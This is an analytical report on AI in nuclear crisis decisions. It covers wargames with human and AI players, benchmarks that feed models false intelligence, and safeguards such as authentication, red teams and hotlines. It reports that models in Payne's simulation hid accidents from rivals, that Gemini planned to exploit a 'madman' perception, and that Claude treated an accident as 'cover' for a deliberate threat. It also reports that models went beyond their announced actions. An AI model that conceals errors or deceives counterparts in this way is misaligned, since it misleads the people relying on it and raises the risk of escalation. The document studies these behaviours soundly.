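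The cyber weapon also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and all but four of them planned to include a cyber attack on its command systems. Over 30% of the teams that did not have the cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway. These teams seem to have misjudged the balance of forces without being misled by a faulty sensor or AI model, although some may just have been hoping to have the weapon.

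Vulnerability mostly had the opposite effect. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. This gives Geist's argument about doubt some support from human players, though they doubted their own command system rather than the location of enemy missiles.

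But the same vulnerability led many teams to delegate the launch decision to lower commanders or automate it. One team in the first scenario told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a cyber attack that killed nobody could start a nuclear war. Presumably, a computer fault that a commander mistook for a cyber attack could too. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons is a greater danger than delegation and automation.

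The researchers deliberately made the weapon stronger than a real one is likely to be, because a weapon that strong would work only against a rival with a highly centralised command network and few backups. In later theoretical work, Schneider (2026) argues that such centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled ones make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely.

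The bigger limitation for Arif's claim is that nobody in the game received false data. The cyber weapon blocks launches but doesn't change the radar picture. A team that had the weapon was right to think itself stronger, and any mistake it made was overconfidence.

AI has since entered games with human players, mostly for other purposes. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO Arctic wargame that tested whether AI could play the enemy. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes games in which intelligence officers try out AI assistants and report what works. An organiser could easily give such an assistant a corrupted document, but these games are meant to explore how the assistants can be used.

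### Twenty-one nuclear crises between AI models

Researchers began putting language models into wargames in earnest around 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations, and most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both studies used models now several generations old.

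*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports the most detailed recent simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received a description of each option but not its score, which was 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

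Three findings about nuclear weapons are easy to confuse:

- Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of games, and at least one side did in all of them.
- At least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in 95% of games.
- All-out nuclear war occurred three times.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), an otherwise careful article on the study, mistakenly gives 95% as the share of games in which at least one side signalled. The second figure also slightly overstates actual nuclear use, because it covers every option scored 450 or more, including two, at 850 and 950, that only threaten a strategic strike. Payne mentions three occasions on which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so nuclear use may have occurred in as few as 17 of the 21 games.

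Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included signals. For actions scored 450 or more, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another. The two figures may differ by a single case, since 5 of 28 would be 18%. Models de-escalated only by reducing their aggression, and none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

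### What the accidents did

The game's rule about accidents is the part closest to Arif's claim. When a model chose nuclear signalling or a more severe action, the software sometimes made that choice one to three steps more severe. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The player whose move had changed learned that it was an accident, but the rival saw only the more severe action.

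There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games (86%), more than the rule would normally produce. Adding the 42 final moves to the 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn gives at most about 310 such actions, so the accident rate was at least about 15%. Either the models nearly always rated the risk of miscalculation as high, or the paper counts accidents and actions differently.

Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other, but the software raised both to the maximum. These games illustrate how an error can turn a limited act into a catastrophic one, but both ended on that turn, so neither shows how a rival would have responded.

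The other 44 accidents are more useful on that point. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their rival about an accident, but none did so explicitly. Some described an advantage in keeping quiet. After one accident, Gemini wrote that it would use the resulting "'madman' perception" to secure its gains, and Claude wrote that an accident might "provide cover" for a nuclear threat it was about to make deliberately. Rivals interpreted accidents as aggression. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias".

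Payne regards this as the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. Assuming the worst is sometimes reasonable, because the models also deliberately went further than they had announced. The paper's percentages imply that about 105 of some 650 actions went well beyond the announcement. Up to 44% of the unpleasant surprises were accidental if those 105 include all the accidents, and up to 30% if they include none. Either way, a rival that treated every surprise as deliberate would often have been wrong.

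The study can't show how much the accidents mattered, because it reports no games without the accident rule and doesn't compare how rivals responded to accidental and deliberate moves of the same severity. The 25% de-escalation rate combines both kinds of move, and most moves were deliberate. The games might have gone much the same way without accidents, given how readily the models escalated on purpose.

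The accidents also changed the players' actions but not their information. Both players saw correctly what had happened, and only the rival's view of the motive was wrong. This resembles a missile going astray more than a false radar track. In a real case of corrupted information, the side that fired would believe it had good reason to, and would not know it had a mistake to admit until someone found the error.

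### How much the AI games say about people

Panda and Reddie see wargames as a way to study human judgment under pressure, so they think a game without humans provides data on language models and very little on how a nuclear crisis between people would go. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because the published writing on nuclear strategy is largely about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and the doubts they express in private rarely reach the training data.

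Payne can answer part of this. He presents the study as being about the models, and says that anyone using them to simulate people must first find out where the two differ. If commanders take advice from such models, how the models behave matters, whatever it reveals about humans. Training data can't be the whole explanation either. All three models were presumably trained on much the same strategic writing, yet they played very differently, and GPT-5.2's behaviour changed with the scenario. It lost every open-ended game against the other models, mostly through restraint. In games with a deadline, it won 75% and reached the tactical nuclear level every time, although these games also had different storylines, so the time limit may not be the only cause. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a similar border crisis with AI players and say in their headline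 that nobody yet knows the answer.

Payne has no good answer to the objection that the game's rules reward escalation. Each turn, territory moves towards whichever side chose the more severe action, and a big enough lead wins outright, so people playing by those rules might escalate too.

The gap between the models' 95% and the 9% of plans that included a nuclear attack in the second scenario of *Hacking Nuclear Stability* is poor evidence that models are more aggressive than people, because the first figure is per game and the second is per decision. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If two players each had a 9% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, at least one would do so in about 95% of 16-turn games. This doesn't show that people and models are equally aggressive, since the human teams faced an invasion and a nuclear threat, while Payne's games began with less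 serious situations.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of single decisions, found a similar pattern. It gave eight models thousands of versions of 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, while nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers. GPT-5.2, which also took part in Payne's tournament, reached the tactical level there in 64% of its games but on only about 3–6% of its decisions.

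### Models that receive false intelligence

One of Payne's scenarios contains something like a false warning. It opens with intelligence reports that the rival is in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear strike, and adds that whoever strikes first will probably survive. The rival has not yet acted. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted that another part of its briefing rated the available intelligence "moderate with significant gaps". It wrote that acting on a flawed report could cause the war it was trying to avoid, and opened by pulling its forces back. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn.

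According to the fourth premise, checks like Claude's response will fail, but this one worked. A handful of games can't show how often such checks would work. Gemini's decision also had other causes, since its stated reasons included three turns of nuclear warnings from its opponent as well as the closing window for a first strike.

Jensen and colleagues measured the effect of alarming text more systematically. In some crisis scenarios, they added sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for the Chinese model GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Someone able to insert such sentences into a briefing would therefore have shifted the advice of some models, but not by much.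 The claim about survival and the suggestion of a nuclear strike always appeared together, so the test can't separate their effects.

The models' own inconsistency was a larger source of error. The researchers asked every question five times, and for 24% of the crisis prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Even without an adversary's interference, two headquarters could send the same model the same accurate report and receive very different advice. The language of the prompt can also affect the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment that fixes nine rounds of a crisis in advance and asks models only for the tenth move, so that only the prompt's language varies. Some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

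*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can't tell on its own whether its information is true or whether important context is missing. In the closest military test of this, *WARBENCH* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues gave nine models 136 battlefield problems based on real conflicts since 1945, then replaced between 20% and 80% of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. For comparison, they also deleted facts in the same proportions.

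False reports harmed the models' decisions more than missing ones did. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 out of 1 for decision quality when its information was intact. It scored 0.74 with 40% of the facts missing and 0.48 with 40% replaced by conflicting reports. The models tended to pick one version of events, apparently at random, and ignore the contradiction. They seldom became more cautious or questioned the source.

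A contradiction is what normally exposes a false report, so this bears directly on whether checks would work. An analyst who asks a model to merge two conflicting reports may get back one confident account and never learn that the reports disagreed. The experiment has several weaknesses, though:

- Few adversaries could falsify 40% of what a headquarters knows.
- The researchers changed facts at random, whereas an adversary would choose the ones that mattered.
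- No human officers tried the same problems, and their scores would surely have fallen too.
- Three AI models did the scoring, two of which had also produced some of the best answers. (Military law experts wrote the criteria.)

The scores also measure sound tactics, such as choosing the right target and protecting friendly troops. A poor score could reflect a needless retreat as easily as a needless attack, so the results don't show that conflicting intelligence makes models escalate.

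### Which premises the experiments reach

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Whether a team had, or faced, a weapon against nuclear command | First: estimates of success influence the decision to attack |
| Payne | The severity of an action, by random accident | Fifth: the rival answers a mistaken act with more force |
| Jensen and colleagues | Alarming sentences in a briefing | Third: corruption can change a decision |
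| Li and colleagues | The share of conflicting or missing facts | Third, and fourth: checks fail to catch the error |

Only the first of these experiments had human players. The other three studied AI models, which matter to the argument mainly as advisers, but in Payne's experiment the models played heads of state. None of the four tests the second premise, that an adversary can corrupt the systems. Testing that requires authorised attacks on real equipment.

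### A direct test

A direct test would need human teams on both sides of a crisis. Organisers would randomly give some teams accurate information and others information with one important falsehood, such as a phantom landing force or an inflated count of their own surviving missiles. Before each decision, every team would write down its chance of winning and how likely it thought an attack was. Organisers could then compare these estimates and the orders that followed across teams, to see whether the falsehood changed what teams believed and whether that belief changed what they did. The opposing team would see only those actions, as in Payne's game, and decide how to respond.

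Two further variations would address the main objections. Some teams should know that their data might be false, because Geist's case for caution depends on that knowledge. The games should also include both accidental errors and falsehoods planted by a team of forgers who know how the players check their information, because nearly all the existing evidence on checking concerns accidental errors. The AI assistants in the CIA's games would be a natural way to deliver both kinds of falsehood.

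The main obstacle is size. Suppose 10% of teams with accurate data would open fire, compared with 25% of teams with false data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the organisers would need about 100 teams in each group. With five players per team, even the simplest version, without opponents, would need about 1,000 people. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* took two years to reach 580 participants. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls on governments and funders to pay for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear decisions, and this study would need that kind of backing.

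AI players could help researchers choose which versions are worth the expense. Payne has put his code online, so researchers could stop a game at the moment of an accident, copy it, and let one copy continue with the action the model chose and the other with the more severe one. Repeating each branch a hundred times would measure the accident's effect, a comparison that is impossible with human players. The same method would work for a false radar report. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between models, already includes an early-warning signal of a nuclear launch, which works only if a player can see the enemy's silo. The signal never went off in any recorded match, so it is still unknown whether models would launch in response to a warning, true or false.

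## Safeguards and their limits

Governments can add safeguards before such experiments are done. Arif's claim needs every premise to hold, so a safeguard has to break only one of them, and several weak safeguards together can be as effective as a strong one. Suppose that four safeguards each halve the chance of a different step: false information gets in, it changes a decision, the checks miss it, and the rival answers with force. Together they cut the risk to a sixteenth of its original level. But this assumes that the adversary doesn't adapt, and one that finds the data link well protected will probably try the radar instead.

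### Keeping false information out

Authentication protects a message on its way from a sensor to a headquarters. The sensor calculates a code from the message and a secret key and attaches it to the message. The headquarters then checks that the code matches the message it received. If someone has changed even one digit in transit, the code won't match. Europe's Galileo satellites now add such codes to their civil navigation signals.

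An authentication code proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. A radar that picks up a false echo will send a false track with a valid code. Someone can also record a genuine satellite navigation signal and rebroadcast it a moment later, which can shift the position a receiver calculates without altering the code.

Records of origin cover more of the data's path, listing when and how the data was collected, who has edited it since, and which software summarised it. For the Minab strike, such a record could have labelled the satellite picture "seven years old". Someone would still have had to read the label, and much of the older data in military databases probably has no such record. A forged cargo manifest could also have an accurate record of origin, if it really did come from the port that the record names.

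Tests with hostile inputs can find weaknesses that neither method covers. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a programme for this, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA acknowledges on the programme's web page, *SABER*, that nobody has demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks on AI in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". This fits the RAND team's finding that its printed patterns stopped working on a real Jeep.

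DARPA's SABER programme aims to build a red team, a group with permission to attack its own side's systems as an adversary would. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) describes a 24-month programme with four stages, in which red teams attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in battlefield settings. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work should run into 2027.

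The programme does not cover language models, which is a large gap. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it concentrates on discriminative AI, meaning models that sort inputs into categories such as "truck" and "tank". SABER would therefore not have tested the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

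Any red team also finds only the attacks it thinks of, and its findings go out of date when a developer updates the model. DARPA wants repeated exercises instead of one-off checks, which addresses the updates, but an adversary may still think of an attack that the red team missed.

### Limiting what one falsehood can change

False information that gets into the system may do no harm if the decision doesn't depend on it alone. In The Forge, Arif recommends independent sensors of different kinds, so that an attack on one channel doesn't disable the whole system. As in the earlier warning example, the sensors must fail for unrelated reasons, so each needs its own model, trained on different data.

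A military can partly test whether two models are independent. Suppose each misreads 1 test case in 100. If their weaknesses are unrelated, both should misread the same case about once in 10,000. If this happens 20 times in 10,000, they share a weakness, perhaps because they were trained on the same images or because both perform poorly in fog. A good result is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary test cases don't show whether an adversary could fool both models on purpose.

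Separate sensors with separate models are expensive, and some current projects combine data instead. Agahi describes plans at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for software that brings together satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that human analysts might miss. Comparing several pictures by hand takes time, so commanders have good reason to want this. A military could use such software and still keep an independent check if it sent at least one raw feed directly to a different team, bypassing the combined system. In 1979, data that bypassed NORAD's computers showed that the reported attack was false.

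Reports could also include their level of uncertainty and the sources of their claims. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that US leaders should at least require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear planning. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, led Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI project, and does not oppose the technology. If the same rule had applied to ordinary intelligence reports, the officers who read about the Chinese ship would have been told that a chatbot had helped to write the report.

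Such labels may not stay useful for long, because readers will stop noticing them once nearly every report has one. A model's confidence figure is also itself an output of the model, and a successful evasion attack can make the model report high confidence in a wrong answer. Naming sources is harder still, because intelligence agencies hide them to protect spies and intercepted channels. The officer about to order a boarding may not be cleared to know that two apparently separate reports came from one informant.

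### Explainable AI

People often propose explainable AI, methods that show why a model gave a particular answer, as a remedy for manipulation. Arif, writing in The Forge, accepts that these methods can help find spurious correlations a model has learned and notice shifts in its behaviour. However, they make the model more transparent without making it more robust.

A printed pattern on the roof of a missile truck could lead a model to label the truck a civilian lorry. An explanation tool might then highlight the roof as the part of the image that most influenced the label. An analyst who wonders why the roof matters more than the launch tube may look again and recognise the missile truck. But the explanation doesn't change the model, which will mislabel the next truck with the same pattern. Making the model robust would take a separate step, such as retraining it on patterned trucks.

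The tool helps even less when the model's input is already false. For a false radar track, it might show that the model classified the object as a bomber because of its speed, altitude and heading. Those values would fit a bomber and the explanation would be correct, even though there was no aircraft. An officer who reads it may well become more confident that the bomber is real.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that methods for working out what happens inside a neural network are not yet mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. If two governments disagreed about why a drone had fired, an explanation from one side's software would be unlikely to settle the dispute.

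### Review and waiting times

Checks fail most often when nobody has the time or the duty to make them, but a rule can provide the time and assign the duty. For example, a coastal battery might be allowed to disperse at once but not to fire until a fixed number of minutes has passed and someone outside the battery has reviewed data from a second source. The rule delays only firing because, unlike dispersal, it cannot be undone.

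Choosing how long to wait is difficult even in a simple case. In the strait example, the commander asked to fire five minutes after the false boats appeared. After a five-minute wait, the boats would have seemed about 8 kilometres away, perhaps close enough for a lookout with a thermal camera to report an empty sea. After a ten-minute wait, they would have seemed 1.5 kilometres away. The lookout could then have been almost certain that the sea was empty, but if the boats had been real, the battery would have had about a minute left to stop them.

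Arif acknowledges in The Forge that human review slows decisions. Militaries bought decision support systems because they are fast, and a commander who has to wait for a human reviewer loses some of that advantage. A rival that learns how long the review takes can plan an attack to fit within that time, or send enough false tracks to keep the reviewers busy while real boats approach. A ship under missile attack may not have time for a useful review.

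In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Horowitz attributes these incidents partly to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. More checking might have saved the aircraft, but the batteries also had to be ready for ballistic missiles that arrive within minutes.

When every decision must go to a reviewer, the review can become a formality. Making it the reviewer's job to find a reason to refuse would partly address this. Horowitz suggests that in missile warning, trusting a good algorithm slightly too little might be a useful hedge against automation bias. Spare batteries and hardened shelters would also make it less dangerous to delay a decision.

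### Human control over launch

The best-known political safeguard is the agreement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding, but it does rule out letting software launch the missiles by itself.

Shanahan welcomes the agreement but thinks it draws attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI in the systems around the launch decision may give leaders false confidence in the information they base it on. The false alarm that almost reached President Carter illustrates this problem. If Brzezinski had called Carter, a human would have had complete control of the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but the warning of 2,200 missiles would still have been false.

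Safeguarding only the official nuclear systems would not be enough. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, and that many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could do so. Some of these connections are deliberate, because the Pentagon's strategy for linking the sensors and commands of all its services includes integrating nuclear command and communications, according to Fujimoto and Benz. An image-recognition model on a surveillance drone could therefore influence a nuclear decision several steps later, and the leader making that decision might not know that AI had been involved.

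Shanahan wants militaries to map these routes in peacetime and brief leaders on them, because in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He concedes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system. Militaries would also have to update the map with every new piece of software. But even a rough map could show a president whether two warnings depend on the same AI model.

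### Hotlines and incident agreements

The remaining safeguards are meant to stop a mistaken act from growing into a conflict. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972.

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft had harassed each other at close range, and ships sometimes collided. The 1972 agreement didn't limit how many ships either side could have. It regulated how they behaved when they met:

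- Ships on surveillance had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's passing ships.
- Each side had to announce dangerous activities on the high seas several days ahead.
- The navies exchanged information on collisions and other incidents through their attachés, and met every year to review them.

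At the yearly meeting, naval officers could settle a complaint among themselves before it became a dispute between governments. Horowitz judges that the agreement slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

His version would similarly have governments share information about the machine learning systems they deploy and warn each other about accidents before the other side had to guess. He recognises that the analogy is weak in one respect, because a sailor can see a gun turning towards the ship, but no outsider can see how much autonomy a drone has, or whether an officer or a program chose its course. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, but the errors most likely to escalate happen in a crisis.

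Horowitz warns that sharing information about AI could also help a rival, by revealing what a military can do or by helping the rival make its own systems more reliable and so more effective. Schelling's argument about the padlock suggests that a state should sometimes want its enemy's warning system to work better. It has no such reason to improve the enemy's targeting, but the same software might do both jobs. States may find it easiest to agree on measures that add safety without adding capability, such as the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but Horowitz admits that the AI equivalent is unclear.

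A hotline has a different limitation, since people will report an error only after they notice it. In the strait example, the battery commander believed the boats were real, so he had no error to report. His headquarters could have telephoned the mainland and demanded that the boats turn back. The mainland would have answered that it had no boats there, but headquarters could not have relied on that answer because an invader would say the same.

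Forged messages can also reach the hotline. Shanahan expects adversaries to use fake audio or video of senior leaders in a crisis, and a third party that wants a war could imitate one side's general. It helps if the people at each end already know each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before any emergency.

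### Admitting a mistake

Crisis communication can fail even without deception. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, killing nobody. The two militaries had a hotline, but India acknowledged the launch only two days later, and Pakistan complained that it had received no immediate warning. India first blamed a technical malfunction, then months later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan didn't retaliate, but it asked for a joint investigation because it didn't trust India's own.

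Pakistan's distrust was reasonable, since a state that had attacked on purpose would have a motive to claim an accident. Suppose a government thinks a missile strike is equally likely to have been deliberate or a mistake. Suppose also that a state would claim a mistake 90% of the time if it had made one, and 80% of the time if it had attacked deliberately. Hearing the claim should raise the government's estimate of the chance of a mistake only from 50% to 53%.

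Evidence that is hard to fake does much better. If a state that had made a mistake would hand over its raw radar recordings 60% of the time, while a deliberate attacker could produce convincing fakes only 10% of the time, the recordings raise the chance of a mistake to 86%. A government that retaliates when it is more than 40% sure of a deliberate attack would still retaliate after the bare claim, but not after seeing the recordings. (All these figures are invented.)

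But the rival can also learn from the recordings how to fool the radar. This is a particular problem for deterrence by denial, because a rival that knows the defender's blind spots may correctly conclude that an attack would now succeed.

Admitting a mistake can reveal to a rival that its spoofing worked. The mainland's electronic warfare unit knew it had sent false echoes, but it couldn't be sure the island had believed them. The island might therefore admit the mistake but keep the cause secret, which would protect the radar but make the admission harder to believe. This trade-off would be easier to accept if the two sides had agreed beforehand what kind of evidence each would show, and a yearly meeting of officers would be a good place to agree on this.

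### International commitments in late 2026

By December 2026 governments had made several promises about military AI, nearly all of them about human involvement rather than the information those humans receive. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and sixty countries had endorsed it when Horowitz wrote in spring 2026. The declaration sets shared norms but has no legal force. An early draft called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" would have addressed some of Shanahan's concerns, but he points out that the final text doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

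The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 is still a political commitment with no treaty to back it. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their Washington summit in September 2026 and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which closely match except that the US text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI".

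Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly if something goes seriously wrong with one of its own models. His description fits an AI model that has got out of control better than a radar that has picked up false boats. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

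ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though the Chinese statement gave few details. This memorandum may matter more for corrupted information, because a naval officer who sees a strange track on the screen would more plausibly use a military line than one for AI incidents.

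Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. This would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to conventional ones. The report relies on Bessent's remarks in a television interview and cites no agreed text. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions a future action plan for "strategic stability", which could eventually supply such a text. Much would depend on the word "major", since two missiles from a coastal battery might not count, and a human ordered those missiles in any case.

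The United Nations has moved slowly. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, but its resolutions don't bind states. One resolution on autonomous weapons has the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Separate UN talks on these weapons ended in November 2026 with the aim of developing regulations by 2028. Russian opposition weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Rules on autonomous weapons could prevent some accidental escalation, but they wouldn't help an officer who orders fire because of a false track.

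None of these promises is easy to verify. Fujimoto and Benz compare them with the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could measure the neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can show whether an officer really examined a recommendation before approving it.
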